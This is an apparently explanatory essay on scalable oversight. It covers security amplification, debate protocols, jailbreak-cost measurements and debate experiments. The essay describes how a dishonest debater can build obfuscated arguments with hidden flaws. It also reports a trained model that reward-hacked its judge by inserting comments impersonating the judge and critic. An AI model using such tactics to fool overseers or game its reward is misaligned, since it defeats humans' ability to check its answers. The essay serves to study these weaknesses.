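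The attacker can be a training process rather than a person. Training a powerful system to produce whatever earns the most human approval is a search, and it may well find outputs, such as tricks or threats, that exploit a weakness in human judgement. A model trained to imitate people also inherits their weaknesses. Security amplification is meant to remove these inherited weaknesses.

The task is to use many copies of a policy A that answers in one second, run for a day, to build a policy A⁺ that is significantly more secure. Christiano uses "significantly" to mean that each step must multiply the difficulty of an attack. Suppose that an attack on the first policy takes 2^20 attempts, about a million. After 60 steps, an attack takes 2^80 attempts if each step doubles the difficulty, but only about 61 million (less than 2^26) if each step adds another million.

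Repeating the construction directly would also multiply the defender's work at every step. A day has 86,400 seconds, so replacing each one-second answer inside A⁺ with a day's work would give a system that needs 86,400 days, or about 237 years, per answer. Christiano therefore alternates amplification with distillation, training a fast model to imitate the slow system. The next step again starts from a one-second policy, so 60 steps take the defender about 60 times as much work as one. The number of steps would be a security parameter if each step really did multiply the attacker's work.

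The first policy must already be fairly secure. If it often fails on random inputs, the copies that are supposed to protect one another will fail too. Christiano thinks people are secure enough to start from, because other people can't reliably exploit a careful person.

Security amplification differs from reliability amplification, which deals with failures that happen at random. If each of three copies independently fails 1% of the time and we take the majority answer, the error rate drops to about 0.03%. Christiano's version is more complicated because a question may have many good answers. Three copies discuss the question, each proposes an action, and they vote on the proposals, so the sound copies must be able to recognise a sound proposal. Voting does not help against a bad input. In a later essay, *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano imagines showing ten copies of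 himself a clever argument for sabotaging their joint work, which would convince all ten if it convinced one.

### The magic phrase

In Christiano's candidate method, meta-execution, many copies of the policy work on an input together, and none sees all of it. Each copy gets a short message that may contain pointers, which are labels such as [x] that stand for another message or copy. A copy can open a pointer, pass it on unopened, question another copy, start a new one or send a reply.

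In one of his examples, the policy fails whenever it reads or even thinks of the phrase "not playing solitaire", and the defender doesn't know this. Suppose an attacker discovers the phrase and sends the sentence "My brother is not playing solitaire". Meta-execution might handle it as follows.

1. The first copy sees only a message like "the string with list of characters [x]". It leaves [x] closed and has other copies divide the string into words.
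2. A separate copy reads each word and answers questions about it. One copy has seen "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire".
3. From their answers, the system builds a description of the meaning, such as "the assertion that [x] satisfies property [y]". Here [y] points to "does not satisfy the property [z]", and [z] points to "is currently performing action [w]".
4. A copy that must decide how to respond can ask what kind of action [w] is, or whether it matters to the user, without putting the words back together.

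No copy has read the phrase, but one might still write it. The attacker could encourage this, for example by asking what the brother is not doing. The copies can't deliberately avoid the phrase, because they don't know which phrase is dangerous. Christiano wants a method that removes flaws without first identifying them, since the attacker may be better than the defender at finding them. He suggests that the copies vary their wording at random. If a copy chooses among 1,000 equally natural wordings, an attacker who has set up the right situation succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. Reliability amplification can reduce such random failures.

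The attacker must then engineer a situation in which the system will probably produce the phrase, rather than just typing it. Christiano expects this to be quite a bit harder, but he has no estimate of how much. If the dangerous phrase were as common as "one more", he would give up, because the starting policy would be too insecure.

Taking every message apart word by word would be extremely slow. Repeating the process avoids this. One step can divide a long message into sentences, and another can make handling single sentences safer by dividing them into words.

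### Limits that Christiano states

Security amplification removes only the weaknesses that came from the human. The learning process can introduce new ones, and some models may be unable to represent a secure policy. The method also can't protect human overseers from the model they are training, because distillation works only if the overseers can already judge what that model is doing.

Some questions also can't be divided into smaller ones, because a person may have a strong intuitive answer but be unable to explain it. If the intuition is wrong, an attacker can build a case that depends on it. Christiano suggests asking the question in many random variants and treating the person's reactions as one piece of evidence among others, which helps if the error depends on the wording.

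An argument that keeps passing review is a more serious obstacle. In meta-execution, a copy convinced by a wrong argument can look at an outline of how it was convinced, in steps like "I concluded that [x] followed from [a] and [b]", and ask whether it should have been. If a single step was faulty, the next round of amplification can examine that step. But some bad argument might convince the copy again when it reviews its own reasoning, again when it reviews that review, and so on without end. Security would then be limited by the difficulty of finding such an argument, however many rounds the defender added.

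Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example, and he wasn't sure that an argument that survives every review should count as bad. This seems to give such an argument too much credit, because all the reviewers are copies of one policy, and an argument that relies on a bias they share could survive every review as easily as a sound one.

He later added a note to the proposal saying that he still thought the general approach was plausible, but that it had become clear that meta-execution could not work on its own.

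### Measuring difficulty in bits

*Universality and security amplification* quantifies the difficulty of finding a bad input. Suppose a well-meaning person produces questions at random, using any strategy that isn't actively malicious, and let µ(Q) be the probability that he produces the question Q. The complexity of Q is k(Q) = −log µ(Q). With logarithms to base 2, a question of complexity k comes up about once in 2^k samples. An attack's complexity therefore measures, in bits, how much selection is needed to find it, much as bits of security measure the work of breaking a cipher.

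The hope is that a group of copies divides every complex question into simpler ones. Half the time, the random procedure picks a question and outputs one of its subquestions. "When did [a] happen?" can come from "was [a] a cause of the Great Depression?", from "was [a] a consequence of the Spanish flu?" and from many other questions, and each of these adds to its probability. If every question leads to N subquestions, then a subquestion Q′ with parent questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on satisfies

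µ(Q′) > (µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N.

With N = 16, we divide by 32, which is 2^5. A subquestion with 32 equally likely parents is therefore at least slightly simpler than they are, and one with 64 is simpler by more than a bit. So a subquestion must omit about five bits of information about its parent before it is any simpler. If every subquestion omitted six bits, the simplest attack on the group would be at least one bit more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Repeating the construction would then double the attacker's search each time, as security amplification requires.

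Someone still has to show that all questions above a certain complexity can be divided in this way, and that an individual can safely answer the rest. Christiano also writes that "there's no way" his measure of complexity is the right one.

Christiano estimates how secure a careful human might be to begin with. A person who checks a question every 30 seconds gets through about 200,000 in a working year, so ten people could check 2 million. Choosing promising questions would find attacks perhaps 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling, so the team could plausibly test whether 100 million (10^8) random questions contain an attack. Christiano would feel safe assuming that 10^8 questions contain none, but unsafe assuming the same of 10^30. He doesn't know where in that range, which is about 27 to 100 bits, attacks would appear. For comparison, a designer of a 128-bit cipher would consider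 a loss of 30 bits a serious failure.

A group of copies can also misbehave when every copy means well. If one copy works out what the user wants and another works out which behaviour would best achieve it, the resulting plan might stop the user from interfering, though neither copy intended this. Christiano expects that, to avoid such combinations, human overseers would need a better theory of which kinds of optimisation are dangerous.

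### Objections to the scheme

Wei Dai, another writer on alignment, pointed out that some skills are lost when a task is divided among copies. For example, a bilingual person can translate a French sentence without being able to explain how, but if no copy may read the whole sentence, the group has to rely on something like a dictionary. Christiano accepts this loss and would work with an "impoverished overseer" that can answer only the billion most common questions. He hopes that enough copies of it could learn what they lack from the outside world.

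Dai replied that helpfulness may depend on the same kind of knowledge. To carry out a request well, a person has to notice ambiguities, guess what the user would object to, and judge when to ask. People mostly can't explain how they do this, so a system made of small pieces could become dangerously literal. The system could consult people outside it, but long questions might manipulate them, and short ones would lose the same knowledge again. This objection is hard to answer because dividing the work into small pieces, which is supposed to provide the security, also destroys the skill.

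Critics also doubted that protecting each copy protects the system. Copies that exchange messages and follow pointers can in principle carry out any computation, so an input could act as a program, with each copy performing a harmless-looking step and the group producing whatever the attacker wants. Attackers already exploit ordinary software in a similar way, by chaining together fragments of its own code. Showing each copy less of the input may even help the attacker, because no copy would have enough information to recognize the attack.

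Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Christiano's approach as a whole. In a summary on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote that Christiano's answers to individual objections seemed to make other difficulties worse. He saw no consistent set of choices with which the scheme would work. Christiano has answered similar criticism by saying that he doesn't assume a system of well-behaved parts behaves well. He argues that misbehaviour comes from particular pressures inside a system, and he aims to combine the parts without creating those pressures. This makes his position coherent but leaves open how to combine the parts that way.

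### What hardness amplification proves

Cryptographers can prove that some problems become harder when combined. The best-known result of this kind is Yao's XOR lemma, which dates from Andrew Yao's work in 1982. The lemma starts with a yes-or-no problem that is only mildly hard, meaning that no program limited to s steps answers more than 75% of random instances correctly. The defender draws k instances independently and asks only whether the number of "yes" answers is odd.

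Suppose an attacker guesses the answer to each of k instances separately and is right 75% of the time. Two wrong guesses cancel out, so his final answer is correct whenever he makes an even number of mistakes, which happens with probability (1 + 2^-k)/2. This is 62.5% for two instances, and for 40 it exceeds one half by less than one trillionth. By the lemma, no program with a budget somewhat smaller than s can do noticeably better, even if it considers all the instances together. The proof is by reduction, since anyone with a program that beat this bound could use it to answer single instances correctly more than 75% of the time, which the assumption rules out.

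Each extra instance adds a fixed amount of work for the defender and halves the attacker's advantage. The lemma requires that the defender draw the instances randomly and independently, and that the attacker need all of them to get the combined answer. In security amplification, however, the attacker chooses the input, all the pieces derive from it, and copies with the same flaws process them. One bad piece may also be enough for the attacker. If 1,000 pieces each independently had a 1% chance of failing, at least one would fail more than 99.99% of the time, so dividing the work could make an attack easier.

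The limit on the attacker is also harder to define than in the XOR lemma, where it is a number of computational steps. Christiano would be satisfied with security against attackers no smarter than the best AI that people could build with the available computing power. Dai objected that nobody knows how to define "no smarter than" precisely enough for use in a proof.

Even with the missing premise, the lemma would prove less than Christiano wants. Security amplification requires multiplying the budget an attacker needs to succeed, and the lemma doesn't do this. It turns a problem on which limited attackers sometimes fail into one on which they do barely better than guessing, but an attacker who can solve one instance completely can still solve k of them with only k times the work.

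### Success rates from 2^-128 to 2^-1

Without such a proof, a defender can only let people attack the system and record how well they do. *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?* (Evans, 2018) compares results in machine learning with those in older branches of security. It covers adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so that a model misclassifies them. Carlini, in *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples*, credits Evans with the comparison and adds the success rate at which each field considers a defence broken.

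| Field | Attack success rate the defence aims for | Broken if attacks succeed at |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2^-128 | 2^-127 |
| Systems security | 2^-32 | 2^-20 |
| Machine learning | 2^-1 | 2^0 |

Cryptographers would call a scheme broken if an attack were twice as likely to succeed as intended, even if the chance was still negligible. In machine learning, a defence that stopped half of all attacks counted as a success, and researchers called it broken only when every attack succeeded. These figures are illustrations from talks, and a guess at a key isn't quite the same unit as an altered picture, but no choice of unit would close the 127-bit gap between the two standards. Carlini repeated the comparison in 2021 in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning* and reported that he and his colleagues had broken all 13 defences they tested, which had been published at leading conferences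 from 2018 to 2020. The defended models' accuracy under attack fell to roughly zero.

These talks were mostly about image classifiers. Since then, much of the testing has moved to the safeguards meant to stop deployed chatbots from helping with things like biological weapons or hacking. An input that gets past such safeguards is called a jailbreak, and a universal jailbreak works for a wide range of forbidden requests. Expert testers still get through sooner or later, so defenders learn little from a success rate. Testers have begun to report instead how much time or money they needed.

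### What it costs to defeat deployed safeguards

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) draws on two years of tests of more than 30 AI systems. For some categories of malicious request, the institute's experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one model as another released six months earlier, though they found vulnerabilities in every system they tested. According to the government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations.

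Xander Davies leads the institute's red team, which attacks models to test them. His *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours over six months, a factor of 42, or a little over five bits. A jailbreak for biological misuse took 5 hours, while one for other harmful content took 10 minutes. Models with downloadable weights were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones.

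A factor of 42 in six months is the sort of multiplication Christiano was looking for, but the companies achieved it differently. Davies attributes the gains to investment in engineering and finds that models' general capability explains only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. Defenders therefore can't expect smarter models to come with better safeguards automatically. No known procedure would produce another factor of 42 each time they applied it.

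Tests made public in 2026 still typically took several hours. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The companies, models and requests differ between tests, so this doesn't show that progress had stopped, but a single determined expert can manage six hours of work.

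In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI published the dollar cost of finding a universal jailbreak for four leading models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*, 2026). Its team ran the same 1,500 attacks, all based on publicly documented techniques, against each model. They counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one area, such as chemistry or cybersecurity. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team found none for GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Fable 5 and put the cost for those two above $14,200.

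The most resistant models thus cost at least 245 times as much to attack as the least resistant, a difference of about eight bits. An attacker who only wants a harmful answer can use the least resistant model that can give it, so the stronger safeguards protect the public less than these figures suggest. FAR.AI describes its test as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning that a model may pass and still be insecure, while one that fails is open to attacks that other companies already know how to stop.

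### Why a measured cost is only an upper bound

If testers defeat a safeguard in seven hours, the fastest attack takes at most seven hours, but a method they missed may take ten minutes. A cipher's security rating can be too high for the same reason, as the attack on SIKE showed. But nobody has shown that defeating a chatbot's safeguards is at least as hard as solving a problem assumed to be hard, so the estimate depends directly on the testers' ingenuity.

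A failed search doesn't give a lower bound on the cost of the cheapest attack either. FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a bound for its own search, and an attack of a kind the team didn't try might cost much less. Even for attacks of the same kind, the evidence is limited. The team assembled 1,000 of its 1,500 attacks at random, and with no successes in 1,000 random trials, the success rate could still be as high as about 0.3% at the 95% confidence level. That is roughly 2^-8, which is much better than the 2^-1 of the earlier talks but very far from 2^-128.

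More testing narrows this gap slowly. If Christiano's team checked 10^8 random questions and found no attack, they could conclude that fewer than about 3 in 10^8 such questions are attacks, a rate of about 2^-25. To lower that bound to 3 in 10^30, they would have to check 10^30 questions, which would take more than 30,000 years even at 10^18 questions a second. These results would also cover only random questions, whereas an attacker will use the best search he has. Dai raised this problem about red teams in general, arguing that they can remove the kinds of weakness they can find, but a different AI may be able to find other kinds.

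Averages can also mislead, because an attacker can often choose an easy target. Evans showed this with an automated attack on a classifier of small photographs. The attack needed an average of about 60,000 queries to find an adversarial example, but only about 16,000 for the 20 easiest pictures. The lower figure is the relevant one if the attacker can use any misclassified picture.

The measured effort is also usually the effort needed to find a jailbreak for the first time. A stolen cipher key normally exposes only the messages encrypted with it, whereas a universal jailbreak works for many requests, and anyone with a copy can use it until the company fixes the flaw. If one person spends seven hours finding it and passes it to a thousand others, the search time averages about 25 seconds per person.

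## Recursive debate and arguments too hard to refute

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training two AI systems to argue with each other in front of a human judge who could not have answered the question alone. Two years earlier, Christiano had proposed security amplification, in which copies of one system cooperate rather than compete. In debate, the attacker is a debater who defends a false answer, and the defenders are the honest opponent, who has to expose the error, and the judge, who has limited time.

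### One line through a tree of arguments

Both debaters see a question and state their answers. They then take turns making short statements until the judge picks a winner. Training rewards only winning, so one side's gain is the other's loss. After training, developers can use the opening answer and skip the debate.

Suppose a judge asks two debaters, Alice and Bob, where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that the express service takes only two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has given up on Alaska. The full case for an answer is a huge tree of points and counterpoints that covers the merits of every destination, but the judge sees only one path through it, chosen by the debaters as each attacks the weakest point in the other's case.

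The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which Irving and his co-authors call an empirical question. In recursive debate, this claim has a simple justification. Alice supports her answer with a few subclaims that together imply it, and Bob attacks one of them. Alice supports that one with smaller subclaims, and so on, until the judge can check a single claim directly. If her answer is false, at least one subclaim is false at every stage, so an honest Bob always has something to attack.

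Counting prime numbers shows how much work recursive debate can save the judge. Alice states how many primes there are below 2^300 and how many lie in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. She then splits that half in the same way, and after about 300 rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check that Alice's counts add up and test whether that number is prime, which a computer can do quickly.

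### What a limited judge can decide

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The prime count is in PSPACE because a program can go through the numbers one by one and keep a running total of a few hundred bits. Irving and colleagues prove that every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play gives the right answer after a polynomial number of statements.

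The proof relies on a textbook result. For every problem in PSPACE there is a fast check H such that the answer to a question q is "yes" exactly when

there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … such that H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

This describes a debate in which Alice chooses x₀, x₂ and so on, Bob chooses the statements in between, and H is the judge. If the answer is "yes", Alice can win whatever Bob says, and otherwise Bob can win. Without any statements, the judge can decide only the problems in P, which he could solve himself. With one statement from Alice, he can decide those in NP, whose solutions are easy to check. Each further turn adds another level of the polynomial hierarchy, and a polynomial number of turns gives all of PSPACE.

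The theorem limits the judge's computation but not the debaters'. The best known method of counting the primes below 2^300 takes roughly 2^150 steps, which at 10^18 steps a second is about three billion times the age of the universe, so Alice could not work out the honest answer and Bob could not be sure which half was wrong. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) describes the theorem as a result about polynomial-time debaters. But one polynomial-time computer could run two such debaters and a polynomial-time judge, so the theorem would then imply that PSPACE equals P, which almost nobody believes.

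In the one experiment that Irving and colleagues ran, both debaters had enough computation to play near-optimally, because the program simulated 10,000 continuations before each move of a six-move game. The debaters saw a handwritten digit, and the judge, a small neural network, saw only six of its pixels. When the pixels were random, the judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing them, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time if the liar had to commit to a false digit at the start, and 74.4% if the liar could change its answer during the game.

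### The dispute over complexity results

*Alignment proposals and complexity classes* ranked several other alignment schemes by the hardest class of problems each could solve with optimally trained models. One commenter argued that a high rank was a bad sign, although some readers took it as a good one. The commenter reasoned that nobody can build a machine that solves problems outside P in practice, so nobody can build optimal debaters if they would solve such problems. The arguments for the safety of debate are about optimal debaters, so on this view they don't apply to any system that will exist.

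Another reader answered that this takes the complexity classes too literally. If people can solve everything in P and machines can solve nothing beyond it, then no machine can do anything that people can't. The classes describe how the computation needed grows with the size of a problem, whereas people and machines have fixed resources. A person can solve a logic puzzle with ten conditions, even though the general problem is NP-complete (as hard as anything in NP). But nobody can multiply a trillion numbers by hand, even though that problem is in P. This reader also found it reassuring when a training method would provably reach the right behaviour with unlimited resources, even though no real system has them. The ranking's author agreed that a proof about optimal play doesn't automatically cover real models, and that a scheme also needs guarantees that hold when play isn't optimal.

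Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only". The theorem is useful as an analogy because it explains how a long disagreement can shrink to something a judge can check. But it doesn't meet the cryptographic standard, which requires a stated limit on the attacker's computation and a feasible amount of computation for the defender. The theorem also leaves open whether the liar or the honest debater would run out of computation first if both had the same limit.

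Their paper already warned about debates over the outcome of a simulation with some randomness at every step. A dishonest Alice can choose the random events so that each step looks plausible but the final result is wildly improbable, and Bob may find no single step to object to.

### Debates between people

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested the idea with people in all the roles. The debaters knew enough physics to tell which answer to a physics problem was right, and one defended that answer while the other defended a wrong one. The first judges, recruited from an online platform, were often careless. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics question wrong, to find attentive judges who couldn't solve the problems themselves.

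The dishonest debaters found many ways to win, and the researchers changed the rules in response.

| What the dishonest debater did | Rule added in response |
|---|---|
| Gave vague answers and steered away from weak points | Both sides state explicit claims and objections, and the debate continues on one of them |
| Made true statements that were misleading together | The opponent can debate whether the statements support the answer |
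| Used an ambiguous phrase and chose its meaning later | The opponent can question a copy of the debater saved when the phrase was used |
| Kept returning to the same question | Choosing where the debate goes next costs points |
| Claimed 99.99% certainty when 98% was right | The score depends on the probabilities stated |

The last rule is needed because, when a claim has a 98% chance of being true, a judge who simply prefers whoever was closer to the outcome will favour the overconfident debater 98% of the time. The rule on saved copies suits AI systems better than people, so in the human version a teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate could answer instead.

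These rules dealt with the tactics they were aimed at, but none of them stopped the dishonest debater from building an obfuscated argument, which is an argument known to contain a flaw that neither side can feasibly locate.

### How to hide a flaw from yourself

To build his argument, the dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. The subclaim must be substantial enough to support his answer and sound like something an honest debater would say. He then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies his answer, and he supports each of these two claims in the same way. He doesn't need to know which claims are false.

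Barnes and Christiano give a version in formal logic. Suppose F is false. The debater picks a statement A that nobody can decide and makes two claims.

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these two claims is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. To defend the first claim, he picks another undecided statement B and makes two new claims, that B implies A and that if B implies A, then A is true. If A is true, both new claims are true. If A is false, exactly one of them is false, and which one depends on whether B is true. The second claim can be split in the same way. Each round doubles the number of claims but still leaves exactly one false, so after ten rounds only one of 1,024 claims is false.

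The honest debater can still be certain that the dishonest argument contains an error, because he has worked out the answer by another method. For example, an expert may solve a physics problem quickly using concepts and instincts gained from many similar problems. He then knows that the dishonest conclusion is wrong, but if the dishonest argument uses a different method, those concepts may not help him judge its individual steps.

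A slightly simplified version of Barnes and Christiano's example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Nobody has publicly identified these primes, but a fast test proves that RSA-2048 isn't prime without revealing them. The dishonest debater says that it is prime. He picks a number X and claims that there is no prime factor below X, and none between X and the square root of RSA-2048. Exactly one of these two claims is false, because exactly one of the two primes lies below the square root. If the honest debater could always say which, repeating the question on smaller and smaller ranges would reveal the factor after about a thousand answers.

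This is a reduction, like the proofs that support ciphers, because anyone who could reliably refute the argument could also factor RSA-2048. Unlike in cryptography, however, the hard problem hinders the honest debater instead of the attacker.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to defeat debate. The honest debater could explain to the judge that testing for primes is easy and factoring is hard, so failing to find an error is weak evidence for one argument and strong evidence for the other. They were more worried by the physics problems, where they could build obfuscated arguments for every question they studied and saw no simple way to distinguish those arguments from honest ones.

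### One false claim in a thousand

An argument could have 1,000 subclaims, one of which is false but indistinguishable from the rest. If the honest debater may challenge only one subclaim for the judge to check, he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) likewise says that the honest debater in this position "can do no better than random guessing".

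A dishonest critic of a sound argument with 1,000 subclaims can say the same thing as the honest critic, that there is an error somewhere but he can't tell where. The judge checks one subclaim and finds it true, but this would also have happened 999 times out of 1,000 with the flawed argument. If the judge began undecided between the two cases, this check raises the probability that the argument is sound from 50% to 50.03%. To reach 95%, the judge would have to check 948 subclaims and find no error.

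No rule for unresolved debates solves this problem. If the judge accepts any argument that survives the challenge, the dishonest debater wins 999 times in 1,000. If the judge rejects any long argument that a critic insists contains an error, honest arguments of that length always lose. If the judge calls a draw, the honest debater gains nothing from being right, and *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes obfuscated arguments as a way for a dishonest debater to force a draw.

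The liar's advantage also grows quickly with the length of the debate, because he only has to write the claims along the path the debate takes. If each round splits one claim into two, 40 rounds require 80 claims from him, while the full tree has 2^40 endpoints, about a trillion. An honest debater who guesses which half is false in each round reaches the false endpoint with probability 2^-40. Even one who could pick the right half 90% of the time would be right 40 times in a row in only about 1.5% of debates. The number of rounds therefore works like a security parameter for the attacker, since each extra round takes him only a little more work while the chance of catching him shrinks exponentially.

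### Attempts to tell the two apart

A judge who distrusts long arguments in which every step matters will also distrust many honest arguments, because they often have the same form. Barnes and Christiano drew trees of honest arguments for comparison, and these had 20 to 30 nodes with less than half of each tree expanded. The two sides disagreed only slightly at the endpoints, at most about 100% against 96%, and the judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side.

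Judges could instead distrust an argument that doesn't match how the debater reached the conclusion. But they would then also distrust honest experts who relied on intuition, because those experts have to build a new argument for a layperson.

One commenter suggested that both debaters write out their whole argument at the start, so that the honest one can look for an unsupported step. This works only for arguments short enough to write out. Another commenter proposed a separate debate about whether the argument is of the suspicious kind. But the honest debater's reason for suspecting it may be that such an approach feels messy to anyone who has solved many similar problems, and a judge without that experience can't check this.

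Barnes and Christiano therefore gave up much of what the 2018 theorem had seemed to offer. They concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only claims in MA, the class of claims with proofs short enough for a fast checker to verify using random numbers. For such claims, the debaters might as well write out the proof and have every step checked by a model trained to imitate a human. Long arguments remain usable if they are robust, meaning that the conclusion holds unless many steps are wrong, because a random check then has a fair chance of finding an error. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) and *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) present protocols based on related restrictions.

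It is less certain how often obfuscation would work in practice. Barnes and Christiano give worked examples but did not measure a win rate, and they had not systematically asked other experts to find the flaws. Their honest trees were small enough for a patient judge to check completely. The tactic mattered less in free-form debates because a dishonest debater had many other tactics. Still, their examples came from ordinary physics problems, and they suspected that AI systems might be better at the tactic than people.

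### Experiments with language models

Most debate experiments with language models have tested whether hearing a debate helps a judge make better decisions. Many use QuALITY, a set of questions about long reading passages. The debaters can read the passage, while the judge sees only short, verified quotations from it, so the judge's lack of information stands in for a lack of ability. Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, which may be right or wrong.

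The first such tests, with human debaters and only one or two turns, produced no significant gain. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let skilled human debaters argue at greater length, and judges reached 84% accuracy, compared with 74% under consultancy. Debates between copies of GPT-4 did not help in the same way. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues got better results from language models by selecting more persuasive arguments. Model judges reached 76% accuracy and human judges 88%, up from 48% and 60% without debate. Zachary Kenton and colleagues extended the tests to tasks without a hidden passage, such as mathematics, and found mixed results.

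These reading tests make an honest debater's work easy, because a single quotation may be enough to show that the opponent has misdescribed the passage. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) also suggests that debaters do better when they are sincere. But an obfuscated argument doesn't depend on persuasive lies, because almost every statement in it is true.

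Several 2026 studies moved to reasoning tasks. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code, logic and mathematics, using pairs such as Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* approximated training by generating several candidate outputs and keeping the most successful. Choosing the best of ten raised accuracy by 20–40%, but was sometimes also enough to exploit the judge's mistakes.

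The most informative experiment so far, reported in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), trained the debaters themselves. The debaters were a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, trained on competition mathematics with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as a fixed judge. In the baseline, the trained model played Alice, who wrote a solution, and the judge voted eight times on whether her final answer was correct. Her reward was the share of favourable votes. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who wrote a short critique before the vote and was rewarded with the share of unfavourable votes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

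Without Bob, Alice became a learned adversary, an attacker whose strategy was found by training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or Bob, among other tricks. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With Bob, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

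| Training signal | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after a critique from Bob | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between a fallible judge and perfect feedback. The gain of two percentage points is modest, but the lasting accuracy is more useful, because developers can't tell when to stop training without known answers. When the judge was weakened further, giving Alice a second turn brought more improvement.

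Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When his critiques had no word limit, they grew long and he won almost every debate, so the researchers had to limit them to at most 150 words. Even then he used bold type and capital letters and complained about trivial ambiguities. In a blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare him to a defence lawyer who argues his case whatever the facts, and accept that he may lie as long as Alice's first answer is right. They also worry that a word limit might keep him from explaining a subtle flaw.

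In one side experiment, Bob had a difficulty similar to the honest debater's. Given the correct answers in training, he learned to recognise whether a solution was right, but he was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judge was too stubborn or its votes too noisy. Obfuscation could produce the same pattern, but it is a less likely explanation because the solutions were short enough for Bob and the judge to read in full.

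None of these experiments tested for obfuscated arguments. Guan and Hou came closest, by training small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on a protocol meant to prevent obfuscation, but the models failed to learn the game at all. The debater that had to judge subclaims stayed at around 60% accuracy, and its opponent's rewards were mostly negative. Guan and Hou acknowledge that they neither built arguments with hidden flaws nor measured obfuscation, and that their debates were too shallow for it to matter much. They propose testing for obfuscation once training is stable, using deep trees with known hidden errors and some branches that are much harder to check than others. Researchers could then count how often the honest side exposes the error.

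## Debate between AIs of equal computing power

Jonah Brown-Cohen and Geoffrey Irving hope that debate protocols can do for AI training what cryptographic protocols do for secure computer systems. They want to prove that honesty wins under clearly stated assumptions about computation that fit real systems. The 2018 theorem on debate does not meet this goal because it assumes both debaters have unlimited computing power. When their computing power is limited, a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither side can feasibly locate.

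Two later protocols assume an honest debater with realistic limits on its computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, one debater writes out a complete argument and the other points to a mistake in it. In prover-estimator debate, the critic only estimates how likely each part of the argument is to be true and does not have to find the mistake. In both protocols, the attacker is whichever debater is dishonest, and the defenders are the honest opponent and the human judge.

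### Human judgement as a black box

To prove theorems about debate, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, model human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers one yes-or-no question in a single step. A task is a list of instructions, some of which consult the oracle. In one of their examples, a researcher asks an AI to review the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Combining the studies' results is ordinary computation, but deciding whether a study has a clear methodological flaw requires human judgement.

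The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what a person would say, which language models have learned to do fairly well, and they may lie about their predictions. The judge consults it by asking a real person. Only the judge's questions take up human time, so the goal is to keep their number small however long the task is.

This model rules out some of the best tools in the theory of interactive proofs. One theorem shows that a single prover with unlimited computing power can convince a fast verifier of any true claim in PSPACE. The theorem's proof translates the verifier's whole computation into algebra, which is impossible if part of the computation is a black box, or oracle, and the theorem is false for some oracles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues avoid this problem by making two provers compete. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) instead extends single-prover proofs to computations that consult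 an oracle.

### Writing out the whole argument

Suppose a task takes T steps. The simplest version of doubly-efficient debate works as follows.

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down the result of every step, including the answers she predicts from the oracle.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong and lists the earlier entries it depends on.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if it consults the oracle. Alice wins if the step is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

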